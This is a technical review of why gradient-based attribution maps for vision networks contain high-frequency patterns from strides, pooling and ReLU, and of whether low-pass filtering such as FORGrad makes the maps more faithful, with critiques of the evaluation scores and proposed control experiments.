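ConvNeXt has no max pooling. It reduces resolution with a 4×4 convolution of stride 4, followed by three 2×2 convolutions of stride 2. Muzellec and colleagues still report results consistent with those for ResNet50V2, including more high-frequency power in white-box maps than in black-box maps, so max pooling is not necessary for this difference. ConvNeXt's two-dimensional spectrum would show whether its strides contribute, because they should produce peaks at lattice points at multiples of 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles in a 224-pixel map.

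These experiments best support the claim that downsampling without enough smoothing adds high frequencies. Max pooling is a clear cause in VGG16, as are strided convolutions in the ResNets that Herdt and colleagues altered. Neither experiment shows which of the two contributes more in networks generally.

### Sharp bends from ReLU

Downsampling also has rivals as an explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested the sharp bend in ReLU, which changes the slope abruptly from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. They replaced it with SoftPlus, a rounded version:

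SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

A small β gives a gentle curve, and as β grows the function approaches ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues changed only β, keeping the layers and training settings the same. They tested plain convolutional networks without shortcuts or batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. In networks trained on Imagenette, expected frequency averaged over 1,000 images was .390 with ReLU and .202 with β = 0.9, in the paper's scaled units. Expected frequency also rose with β on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, in experiments repeated with ten random starts.

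ReLU's bend at zero can roughen an attribution map even without any stride. Suppose a row of units has inputs −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, and receives a constant gradient in the backward pass. ReLU multiplies that gradient by 0, 1, 0 and 1, which makes it alternate. SoftPlus with β = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.46, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.57, so it stays nearly constant.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the result differently, with a theorem that links response frequency to spatial frequency. They treat the trained network as a sum of bumps, each centred on a training image. They then picture a row of the photograph and the same row of a training image as two curves. Where the curves cross, their difference passes through zero. If the bump has a sharp peak at zero, the gradient jumps at that point in the row, and a jump contains high spatial frequencies.

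The experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem. The proof applies the bump to the difference at each pixel separately, but in the neural network theory the bumps come from, they depend on the distance between whole images. The gradient of such a bump is proportional to the difference between the two images, so it is as smooth as the images, even where the curves cross.

The experiment also has limits. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each network at a fixed validation accuracy, 60% for Imagenette, to make the networks comparable. Without this cap, the smoother networks were less accurate, so smoothing the activation also changes what a network can learn. Before taking the Fourier transform, the researchers replaced each gradient value with its rank within the map, which can strengthen a faint grid or weaken a strong one.

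Their other comparisons show that the activation is only one influence. Batch normalisation clearly increased high-frequency power and shortcuts increased it slightly, while going from four to seven layers made little difference. In a vision transformer, the expected frequency was .239 with ReLU and .248 with GELU, although GELU is smoother and was predicted to give the lower value. ConvNeXt's white-box maps have extra high-frequency power even though it uses GELU instead of ReLU.

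This evidence does not rule out strides as a cause, because the plain networks kept the same downsampling layers throughout and expected frequency combines grids and speckle in one number. A fuller experiment would train four networks, one for each combination of ReLU or SoftPlus with ordinary or smoothed downsampling. If ReLU causes the speckle and strides cause the grid, replacing ReLU with SoftPlus should reduce the speckle but leave clear phase differences, while smoothing the downsampling should remove those differences. The two effects may not add up, because ReLU makes the incoming gradient uneven and a strided layer then copies that unevenness to higher frequencies.

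### Two older explanations

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that gradients at nearby inputs become less similar as networks get deeper. They first tested networks that take a single number as input, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually with the input. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise. The gradient of a 50-layer network with shortcuts was between these two extremes.

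Balduzzi and colleagues proved that, in plain ReLU networks, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. At 24 layers this is less than one in ten million. With shortcuts and batch normalisation, it falls only in proportion to 1/√L. These results hold before training, and they expected this loss of correlation to weaken as a network learns. An untrained network is a poor control for this explanation because it shows the effect at its strongest.

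Shattering is a loss of correlation between gradients at different inputs, not between neighbouring pixels of one map. It therefore explains why a derivative changes when someone adds faint noise to the photograph, but not why a map would have a pattern with a particular spatial period. Balduzzi and colleagues found that shortcuts preserve this correlation, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues found that shortcuts slightly raise high-frequency power. Mehrpanah and colleagues note the tension, which may arise because the two groups measured different things.

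In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that the noise arises because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs. They listed three earlier explanations and complained that nobody had tested them rigorously: that the noise accurately describes the network, that ReLU and max pooling make the gradient jump, and that important features get small gradients once the output has levelled off. They did not list strides, although Odena and colleagues had described their effect on gradients three years earlier.

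To test their idea, Kim and colleagues covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10×10 patch of random pixels and trained a classifier on these images. The patch carried no information about the class, and test accuracy did not change significantly. The gradient inside the patch was still nonzero, which they took as proof that gradient maps can be misleading.

The result supports a weaker conclusion. The patch was useless for the task, but a nonzero gradient still means that changing the patch slightly would change the network's output. In a second experiment, on 100 images, masking hidden-layer activations in the background affected the classification less than masking those on the object. The network seemed to pass on background and object features about equally often, though this was judged by eye. This may explain why backgrounds receive gradient at all, but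 not why the gradient forms a grid or varies from pixel to pixel.

The random patch could still serve as a control for strides. Averaging the gradient over thousands of different patches largely cancels the fine detail specific to any one patch. If a pattern remains and its period matches a cumulative stride, it would have to come from the layers.

### The dispute over the upturn

Two papers explain a rise at the very top of the spectrum differently. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that striding causes it. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that it shows the model's reliance on object edges, because these are distinct in Fashion-MNIST and less so in CIFAR-10. Their caption is ambiguous about where the rise is absent, since it attributes the absence to CIFAR-10's weak edges but refers to the panel for Imagenette at the smaller size. If the panel reference is right, the rise appeared for the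 same kinds of objects at one image size but not the other, which the edge explanation alone does not predict.

The position of the rise makes a grid plausible. For 224-pixel images, Mehrpanah and colleagues' curves extend to about 150 cycles, which is in the corners of the two-dimensional spectrum. The checkerboard from a stride of 2 also peaks in those corners.

Both explanations may also be partly right. If the gradient is strongest along the outline of an object, a strided layer will produce its strongest grid there. Blurring the photograph could then remove the rise even though the stride created it, so a test with blurred images would not distinguish between the two explanations.

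The one-pixel shift test can show whether the rise in the curve comes from edges or from a stride grid, if one first filters both maps to keep only the frequencies where the curve rises. When the photograph moves by one column, edge detail moves with it. The area covered by a stride grid along the same edge also moves with the outline, but if the grid's bright pixels were on even columns before the shift, they are still on even columns afterwards. If the bright pixels move to the odd columns instead, the rise comes from the edges.

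## Low-pass filtering the gradient and rescoring the map

One can filter out the fine pattern and check whether the map improves, without tracing the pattern to a layer. When Muzellec and colleagues did this with a low-pass filter, most white-box methods scored higher. Whether this makes the pattern an error depends on what the scores measure.

### Scores based on removing pixels

To compute the deletion score, one ranks the photograph's pixels by attribution and replaces them step by step with a fixed value, such as zero, starting with the highest-ranked. At each step, one records the probability that the model gives to the original class. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

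Suppose each step changes a quarter of the pixels:

| Share of pixels changed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Probability, insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

The faithfulness score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, here 0.33. A random ranking scores zero on average if both curves use the same replacement value, because deleting a random half of the pixels then gives the same kind of image as inserting a random half.

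The details differ between papers, so their scores are not directly comparable. *FRInGe* (2026) ranks each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three colour channels and uses a local average as the replacement, over a window 23 pixels wide for a 224-pixel image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses zeros for deletion and a blurred photograph for insertion, while Muzellec and colleagues use zero for both. Sarpong and Commey point out that "faithfulness" also has other meanings. One is that the attributions add up to the change in the output, which integrated gradients achieve by design.

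μFidelity does not use a ranking. One picks a random set of pixels, sets them to the replacement value, and notes how far the class score drops and how much attribution the set had in total. After many random sets, μFidelity is the correlation between the drops and the totals.

### FORGrad and its results

FORGrad, a method by Muzellec and colleagues, takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets everything above a cut-off frequency to zero, transforms back and builds the attribution map from the filtered gradient. To choose the cut-off, they used 1,280 ImageNet photographs to test values from 224, which leaves the gradient unfiltered, down to nearly zero. For each combination of network and attribution method, they kept the cut-off with the highest average faithfulness score, then computed the final scores on 1,280 other photographs.

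The table shows their results for ResNet50. Paired numbers are the scores before and after filtering. The times are for 100 photographs and include filtering where it was used.

| Method | Faithfulness score | μFidelity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 41.3 |
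| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 48.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 7.05 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 40.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.40 | 5.24 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.39 | 368 |
| RISE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 626 |

The filter takes almost no time to run. With it, SmoothGrad scores within 0.04 of RISE in about a thirteenth of the time, and the plain gradient scores higher than Occlusion in less than a second. The filter also did not change the results of the random-weights check, so methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights before filtering still produced maps that did not depend on them.

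The exception is VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. Its score fell by 0.01 with filtering. The procedure allowed for no filtering, so the chosen cut-off must have helped, or at least done no harm, on the first set of photographs but not on the second. The drop is small next to the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 that the paper reports. VarGrad's unfiltered score of 0.36 is more informative, because it shows that a method can score nearly as high as the best filtered one without filtering the gradient.

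For ConvNeXt, the plain gradient improved from −0.01 to 0.06, but integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The gains were also smaller for the vision transformer.

Muzellec and colleagues also combined faithfulness, μFidelity and stability (how little adding noise to the photograph changes the map) into one ranking. For ResNet50, white-box methods already held four of the top five places before filtering. They hold at least four after filtering, which is the result Muzellec and colleagues emphasise.

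### Why μFidelity hardly moved

μFidelity changed by at most 0.02 for the methods in the table. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure toward high frequencies, which they tested with two kinds of random map. The smooth maps had a single soft blob at a random place, and the scattered maps had the same pixel values spread over the whole image. Neither kind contained any information about the model.

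| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness score | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

The scattered maps have a much higher μFidelity than the smooth ones. The larger problem is that they score 0.310, far above the zero expected of a map unrelated to the model. This may be because the random sets differed in size, and a larger set tends to have both more attribution and a bigger effect on the output. RISE, the best method by faithfulness score, is only 0.03 above the scattered random maps on μFidelity. As computed here, μFidelity is too weak a test to confirm the gains from filtering or to count against them.

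Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness score, by contrast, has no apparent bias. Yet the scores of scattered and smooth random maps differ by 0.059, as much as filtering improved the score of gradient times input. The difference comes entirely from deletion, since the smooth maps do slightly better on insertion. On deletion alone, the scattered random maps score almost as well as the real gradient.

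### The filter removes far more than the grid

In the paper's worked example, which uses gradient times input, the best cut-off is 10. This can be read as keeping waves of up to 10 or up to 5 cycles per image, and either way fewer than 1% of the map's 50,176 frequencies remain. The grid from a stride of 2 is at 112 cycles and the grid from a cumulative stride of 4 starts at 56, so a cut-off of 50 would be enough to remove both. A cut-off of 10 also removes speckle from max pooling, fluctuations from ReLU and any real fine detail, but if it keeps waves of up to 10 cycles, it leaves ResNet50's 7-cycle grid in place.

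The best cut-off also varied between ResNetV2 networks of different depth, and between attribution methods on the same network. These networks reduce resolution by the same steps, so their grids lie at the same frequencies. If the gain came only from removing the grids, the best cut-offs should be similar. The variation suggests that the procedure mainly finds the amount of smoothing that suits each method and the score.

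A narrower filter could isolate the architecture's contribution. For strides of 2 and 4, the grid has fifteen points in the two-dimensional spectrum. Filtering out everything within 10 cycles of each point would also remove most of the copies that a slowly varying gradient leaves around the points, while discarding only about a tenth of all frequencies. A control filter could remove areas of the same size elsewhere in the spectrum, at similar distances from the centre. If the narrow filter achieved most of the plain gradient's gain of 0.10 and the control did not, the grid would be the main reason for the low score. Muzellec and colleagues did not report such a test, so their scores measure the benefit of heavy smoothing rather than of removing the grid.

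### Removing neighbouring pixels together

A smooth map gives neighbouring pixels similar ranks, so the test removes or restores whole patches at once, whereas with a speckled map it removes isolated pixels. The model therefore receives different images during the test, even if both maps highlight the same parts of the photograph.

For small changes, the effect of removing a patch is the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change in value. In an evenly coloured area, all the pixels change by about the same amount, so an alternating +1, −1 pattern in the gradient cancels out. A low-pass filter computes much the same local sums, so the filtered gradient is well suited to predicting the effect of removing a patch. This would be true even if the model responded strongly to alternating patterns, because removing patches does not test that response.

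In an artificial example of how grouping affects the two curves, an image consists of four 2×2 patches and a model outputs the share of patches that are complete. Every pixel matters equally, so no ranking of the pixels is more correct than any other.

| Order of the pixels | Insertion | Deletion | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by patch | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| One pixel from each patch in turn | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

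Insertion favours the smooth order, because the first complete patch appears after four pixels instead of thirteen. Deletion favours the scattered order, because removing four pixels breaks all four patches. The two biases cancel in this example, but nothing makes them cancel exactly in a real network. With the random maps, deletion clearly favoured scattered pixels, while insertion barely favoured smooth blobs.

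The overall bias against smooth maps does not necessarily make the gains from filtering more convincing, because the random blobs often missed the object. Putting back a patch of the object may raise the class probability much more than putting back a patch of background, which has little effect. Grouping could therefore help a map that already roughly locates the object, and the random maps cannot test this.

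The separate insertion and deletion scores fit this explanation. Muzellec and colleagues report them for a version of the test that replaces pixels with random noise. The filter raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. Across seven white-box methods, the deletion score improved only once, by 0.01. Their statistical analysis of the main results likewise found strong evidence for an effect on insertion (a Bayes factor of 11) and little for an effect on deletion (1.8).

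A smoother map does not always score higher, however. Integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Filtering before this multiplication lets the photograph's own detail back into the map, whereas filtering the finished map removes it. The smoother map scored lower, 0.26 against 0.31, and gradient times input showed the same pattern, 0.22 against 0.26. For SmoothGrad, filtering first also scored higher, 0.37 against 0.32. This is odd, because averaging and filtering give the same result in either order as long as the gradients keep their signs and the cut-off is the same. The implementation may have taken absolute values in between or used different cut-offs.

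A useful control would replace the removed frequencies with random waves of the same strength. If the map's score then fell back to its original level, the fine detail would be no better than random waves for ranking pixels. If the score fell further, the fine detail would contain information about the model, and the filter would have raised the score despite discarding that information.

### The choice of replacement value

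*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the replacement value can determine which method scores best, even for the same linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input gives the best ranking. Integrated gradients, RISE and Occlusion agree with it in a linear model. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel instead changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, whatever the pixel's own value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become the best methods.

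Picard and colleagues, who include FORGrad co-author Fel, found similar instability in ResNet50. Across more than 15 attribution methods and 2,000 photographs, the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The ranking by insertion score was steadier, but this was because 80% of the insertion area accumulated while the images were still unlike anything in the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion area accumulated on fairly normal images. They therefore doubt that the steadiness of insertion makes it reliable, which matters for FORGrad because its gains come mostly from insertion.

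Replacing pixels with noise instead of zero also changes the size of those gains. The plain gradient still improved, from 0.17 to 0.28. But SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, and that of integrated gradients from 0.07 to 0.01. Filtered SmoothGrad scored 0.21 and RISE 0.34, so the claim that filtering brings white-box methods level with black-box ones holds for some replacements and not others. (The paper also lists 0.35 for filtered gradient times input, but the insertion and deletion scores beside it, 0.33 and 0.11, give only 0.22.)

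*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports a more reassuring result for ConvNeXt. Switching the replacement between noise, zeros and blur changed the scores of three methods but not their order. The scores were far apart to begin with, so the test could hardly have detected the smaller reversals that matter for FORGrad.

### Tuning a method on its own score

FORGrad sets the cut-off using the same score later used to evaluate the method. Evaluating it on new photographs guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the first set, but not against a bias in the score, which is the same for both sets.

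An experiment in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows how far such a bias can go. Zhang and McMillan adjusted maps directly to maximise the insertion score. These maps got the highest scores of any method on the convolutional networks they tested, but were fragmented. To find out why the maps scored so well, they switched off channels near the end of the network until the class probability for the original photograph had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test without these channels, and about 79% to 82% of the score remained. The inserted pixels had raised the class probability largely through features that the original classification did not depend on.

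FORGrad adjusts one number per method and network, so it is far less able to exploit the score. The experiment also shows that smooth maps do not always score higher on insertion. Still, a high score is weak evidence that a map describes how the model classified the photograph.

*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* changes the low and high frequencies of the photograph separately and uses a short insertion test to choose the balance between them for each image. This choice raised the insertion score, the measure it was tuned on, on all five networks. Agreement with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, an independent measure, improved in only three of ten comparisons and worsened in one. On two of the networks, the best fixed balance gave more weight to high frequencies, so the assumption that useful information is always in low frequencies may not hold for every model.

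*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also retested FORGrad and found smaller gains than the original study. The plain gradient rose from 0.294 to 0.308, integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407, and Grad-SHAP, a related method that averages gradients over several baselines, from 0.343 to 0.354. The table's caption names ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores are identical to averages over four networks elsewhere in the paper. If the filtered scores are also averages, we would expect smaller gains, because FORGrad helped ConvNeXt and the vision transformer less in the original study. The retest supports a modest improvement, but not one as large as originally reported.

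### A test without removing pixels

Smoothing can also improve a map's score on a test that removes no pixels. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged photographs of four different classes in a 2×2 grid and computed a network's attributions for one class. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell on that class's photograph, which would be 25% if the attribution were spread evenly. For VGG19, blurring the finished maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input raised this share considerably, and wider blurs raised it more. The widest blur was 257 pixels across, on a grid 448 pixels across.

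Blurring lets positive and negative attributions cancel, which leaves the net contribution of each region. With such a wide blur, the test can show whether a map identifies the right quarter of the image, but not whether the fine detail was wrong.

For gradient times input, the benefit of smoothing disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, including a version of VGG19 that was otherwise nearly identical to the one without it. Both versions have the same pooling layers, so the presence of downsampling artefacts is not enough to predict whether smoothing will help. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions, so summing neighbouring ones no longer gives a meaningful total.

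They also built a version of the test in which the other three photographs could not affect the output at all, so the correct attribution for those photographs is zero. The unsmoothed gradient is exactly zero there. Blurring made the maps slightly worse because it carried attribution across the borders.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues judge smoothing by the opposite standard. In their view, a smoothed map describes a different function, which they call a surrogate, and the difference from the original model is a loss of faithfulness. They define the explanation gap between a model f and its surrogate f̃ as

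G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

with the integral taken over the data. The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition.

SmoothGrad fits this description well, since its signed average is the gradient of the model's output averaged over noise. For many methods, though, nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the method's map as a substitute. The table gives each map's expected frequency in their scaled units, with this difference in brackets.

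| Map | Plain ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.263 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.247 (0.017) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.294 (0.031) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.133 (0.130) |

By this measure, Grad-CAM is furthest from ResNet50 and SmoothGrad is fairly close to it. For the smaller network without shortcuts, SmoothGrad is slightly further from the network than Grad-CAM is.

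Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the gap with its substitute by assuming that surrogates leave low frequencies unchanged and lose only high ones, which lets them drop the low-frequency part of the integral. Any loss of high frequencies then counts as a loss of faithfulness, so the measure cannot show that a filter removed something irrelevant. Scores based on removing patches have the opposite limitation, because they cannot show that a filter removed something real. The derivation also concerns response frequency, while expected frequency is spatial, and the theorem meant to link the two has the weakness described earlier.

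The substitute can also miss large errors. Shifting or rotating a map does not affect the gap. Its proponents count this as an advantage, but it means that a map moved from the dog to the sofa has a gap of zero. In the plain network, guided backpropagation has a smaller gap than SmoothGrad, although its maps depend little on the network's weights.

A spatial filter such as FORGrad's doesn't need the substitute. The squared distance between the plain gradient and its filtered version is exactly the energy of the frequencies removed. For a gradient with equal energy at all frequencies, a cut-off of 10 would remove more than 99% of that energy. Real gradients have more energy at low frequencies, so the share removed would be smaller, but it is easy to compute and worth reporting beside any filtered map.

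The objection that smoothing describes a different function also applies less directly to FORGrad than to SmoothGrad. Let L be the low-pass filter and z a pattern that is filtered and then added to the photograph x, so that the model's output is f(x + Lz). The gradient of this output with respect to z, at z = 0, is the filtered gradient, L∇f(x). The filtered gradient is therefore the original model's exact sensitivity to small, smooth changes in the photograph.

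The filtered map omits the model's sensitivity to fine changes in the image. Muzellec and colleagues regard this sensitivity as noise, partly because the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image about as well as the full one. Neither a higher faithfulness score nor a larger explanation gap can establish whether they are right, because the score rises with smoothing for several reasons and the gap grows with smoothing by construction. If the model responds to a faint one-pixel checkerboard, a map filtered at 10 cycles will not show that response.

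## Testing whether the model responds at the suspect frequencies

An exact gradient measures the model's sensitivity to very small input changes, even where the gradient's pattern comes from the layers. For example, with the filter (1, 1, 1)/3 and a stride of 2, adding 0.03 to the even pixels and subtracting 0.03 from the odd ones raises every output of the layer by 0.01. The grid in the gradient therefore predicts a real change in the score.

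In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena and colleagues write that such a network will be much more sensitive to some pixels than others "for no good reason". The stride determines which pixels these are, regardless of what the photograph shows. But this uneven sensitivity is part of how the model computes its output, so a map is accurate in showing it. Only experiments can establish whether it affects the model's response to visible changes or its classification of ordinary photographs.

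### The first-order approximation test

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the high frequencies in the gradient help to predict how the output changes. For a photograph x and a small perturbation ε, the gradient gives the approximation

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

They replaced the gradient with a low-pass filtered version, ∇_σ f(x), and measured the error

ζ(x, σ) = ‖f(x + ε) − (f(x) + ε · ∇_σ f(x))‖₂

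Dividing this error by the unfiltered gradient's error gives 1 if the filter did no harm. The cut-offs ran from 224, which removes nothing, down to 5. The controls were four gradients without relevant information: all zeros, a gradient with its values shuffled, uniform random noise, and soft Gaussian blobs at random places.

For ResNet50, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient even after heavy filtering, and the controls had larger errors. For ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the zero and shuffled gradients had about ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient, and the blobs had at least twice its error. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are less informative than the low ones. They also write that removing the high frequencies does not affect the model's prediction, but no filter applied to the gradient could affect it, because the model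 produces its output before the gradient is computed.

The paper describes the zero gradient as a synthetic low-frequency gradient, although it contains no frequencies. A zero gradient predicts no change in the output, so its error shows only how much the output changed. A better control would keep the high frequencies of the real gradient and discard the low ones. If that gradient predicted the change better than zeros did, the high frequencies would contain information about the model.

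### Why the choice of perturbation decides the result

The equality of energy over pixels and over frequencies, used earlier to compare pooling layers, is known as Parseval's theorem. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) uses it in its proofs about noise. Applying it to the sum and the difference of two maps gives a similar rule for their product. With the scaling used earlier for an N×N map,

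ε · ∇f = N² · Σ E*[k, l] · G[k, l]

where E and G are the spectra of the perturbation and the gradient, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Each frequency contributes separately. Filtering the gradient removes the terms above the cut-off, but those terms are zero anyway if the perturbation has no energy there.

For example, a linear model's gradient might alternate between 2/3 and 1/3 across ten pixels, as with the filter (1, 1, 1)/3. A low-pass filter turns this gradient into 1/2 everywhere.

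| Change to the ten pixels | Actual change in the output | Prediction from the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to each | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add and subtract 0.1 in turn | 0.17 | 0 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | Typically 0.17 | Typically off by 0.05 |

The filtered gradient always passes a test that uses a smooth perturbation, but it does no better than a gradient of zeros when the perturbation is at the grid frequency.

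Muzellec and colleagues say that they used different values of ε, but not how they drew them. Their results rule out adding the same amount to every pixel. Shuffling a gradient leaves its sum unchanged, so in that case the shuffled gradient would have predicted the change just as well as the real one.

White noise, which has equal energy at every frequency, is also unlikely. If the zero gradient's error is ten times the filtered gradient's, the removed frequencies can hold at most 1% of the gradient's energy. Even if it is only twice as large, they can hold at most 25%. Yet the most heavily filtered gradient keeps only waves of up to about 5 cycles, and the white-box maps in the same paper have noticeable energy almost everywhere.

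The perturbations therefore probably had most of their energy at low frequencies. If so, the test shows that the filtered gradient predicts the effect of smooth changes, which is true by construction, but it reveals little about the grid.

### Adding waves to the image

A more direct test is to add a wave of a single frequency to the photograph and see how the output changes. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Tsuzuku and Sato did this for every frequency and counted how often the predicted class changed. The Fourier heat map from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) is a similar test. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the method as adding waves of equal energy with a random sign and plotting the error rate for each frequency.

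A test for a stride grid works better if it records the class score before the softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, because a real response may be too small to change the predicted class. For ResNet50 and 224-pixel images, four sets of vertical stripes are enough for a first test.

| Cycles per image | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 112 | The finest grid frequency, from the stride-2 first layer |
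| 109 | Almost as fine, but not on any of the network's grids |
| 81 | Fine detail further from the finest grid frequency |
| 4 | A slow variation in brightness |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Resize and crop the photograph before adding the stripes, since resizing afterwards could weaken them or change their frequency.
2. Give all four waves the same energy. Stripes that alternate between +1 and −1 have twice the energy of a smooth wave with the same peaks, so the other three waves need peaks 1.4 times as high.
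3. Add each wave at several strengths, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Use both signs, and also shift the three slower waves sideways by a quarter of a cycle.
4. Compare each change in the score with the gradient's prediction, ε · ∇f.
5. Repeat this for a few hundred photographs, and average both the signed changes and their sizes.

The gradient's spectrum gives the predictions to test in step 4. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of the input gradient equals the derivative of the output with respect to each frequency in the image. This follows from the chain rule, because an image is a sum of waves and the transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths. A peak at 112 cycles in the gradient therefore predicts that the output will be relatively sensitive to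 faint alternating stripes added to the image.

If doubling the strength of the stripes doubles the change in the model's output, and reversing the stripes reverses the change, the prediction holds at that strength. If the change is far smaller than predicted even at a strength of 1, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only for images very close to the photograph.

The size of the response at 109 cycles is a limited control, because a stride-2 layer folds this wave into one of 3 cycles and the filter (1, 1, 1)/3 passes the 109-cycle wave almost as strongly as the 112-cycle one. Similar responses at 112 and 109 cycles therefore don't rule out the stride as the cause, especially if the response at 81 is much weaker.

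Averaging the signed changes separates the two frequencies better. Over many varied photographs, the average gradient should keep only patterns that repeat with the network's strides. The average response at 112 cycles can therefore stay large, while the responses at 109 should mostly cancel, though borders and centred objects can leave a small remainder. Averaging within one class at a time also helps, because the grid's sign may differ between classes.

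Clipping pixel values can spoil the test. A white sky cannot get brighter, so only the dark stripes remain and the sky also becomes darker on average. Reducing the photograph's contrast slightly beforehand avoids this. Responses in different colour channels can also cancel, as gradients can. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to all channels, and Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient over the channels, so both could miss a response that testing each channel separately would catch.

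Tests with single waves can also underestimate how strongly a strided layer can respond. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that, without activation functions and with wrap-around padding, the patterns a strided layer amplifies most are combinations of the frequencies it folds together. With stride 2 in both directions, each group contains four frequencies, and a combination of them can change the layer's output up to twice as much as the most effective single wave of the same energy.

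### Removing frequencies from the image

The opposite test removes frequencies from the photograph and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Krishnamachari and colleagues did this with ResNet50 networks trained on 25 ImageNet classes. They trained one network in the standard way and others with a penalty on the share of the gradient's power outside a chosen band. The penalty shifted the networks' sensitivity toward either low frequencies (below about 37 cycles) or high ones (above about 75).

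| Training | Accuracy on unfiltered photographs | Keeping up to 37 cycles | Keeping up to 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 77.2% | 54.2% |
| Sensitivity moved to low frequencies | 84.4% | 83.0% | 67.8% |
| Sensitivity moved to high frequencies | 87.3% | 78.2% | 52.2% |

The standard network lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy when the filter removed everything above 37 cycles, including the grid frequencies of ResNet50's first two downsampling steps. It therefore used some fine detail, or was at least disrupted by its removal. The second network was almost as accurate on unfiltered photographs and lost much less, so a network can do this task without being very sensitive to high frequencies.

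The third network's gradient was strongest above 75 cycles, yet the network still classified 78.2% of the photographs correctly with everything above 37 cycles removed. Its gradient was therefore a poor guide to the frequencies it needed. This may be because small changes to the low frequencies in each photograph barely affected its output, even though the larger low-frequency differences between classes still mattered.

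A filter at 37 cycles removes far more than a grid. Applying the narrow filter proposed earlier for gradients to the photograph can test the grid itself. The control filter should remove frequencies where the photograph has similar energy, because removing a strong component changes the image more.

Filtered photographs look different from the training images, so accuracy can fall even if the model did not use the missing detail. A stronger sign that it did is when the filter removes the evidence for one answer and the model switches to another.

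Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested an open version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the model's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 60% of the time. This share rose steadily with blurring, so fine texture had influenced the model's answers.

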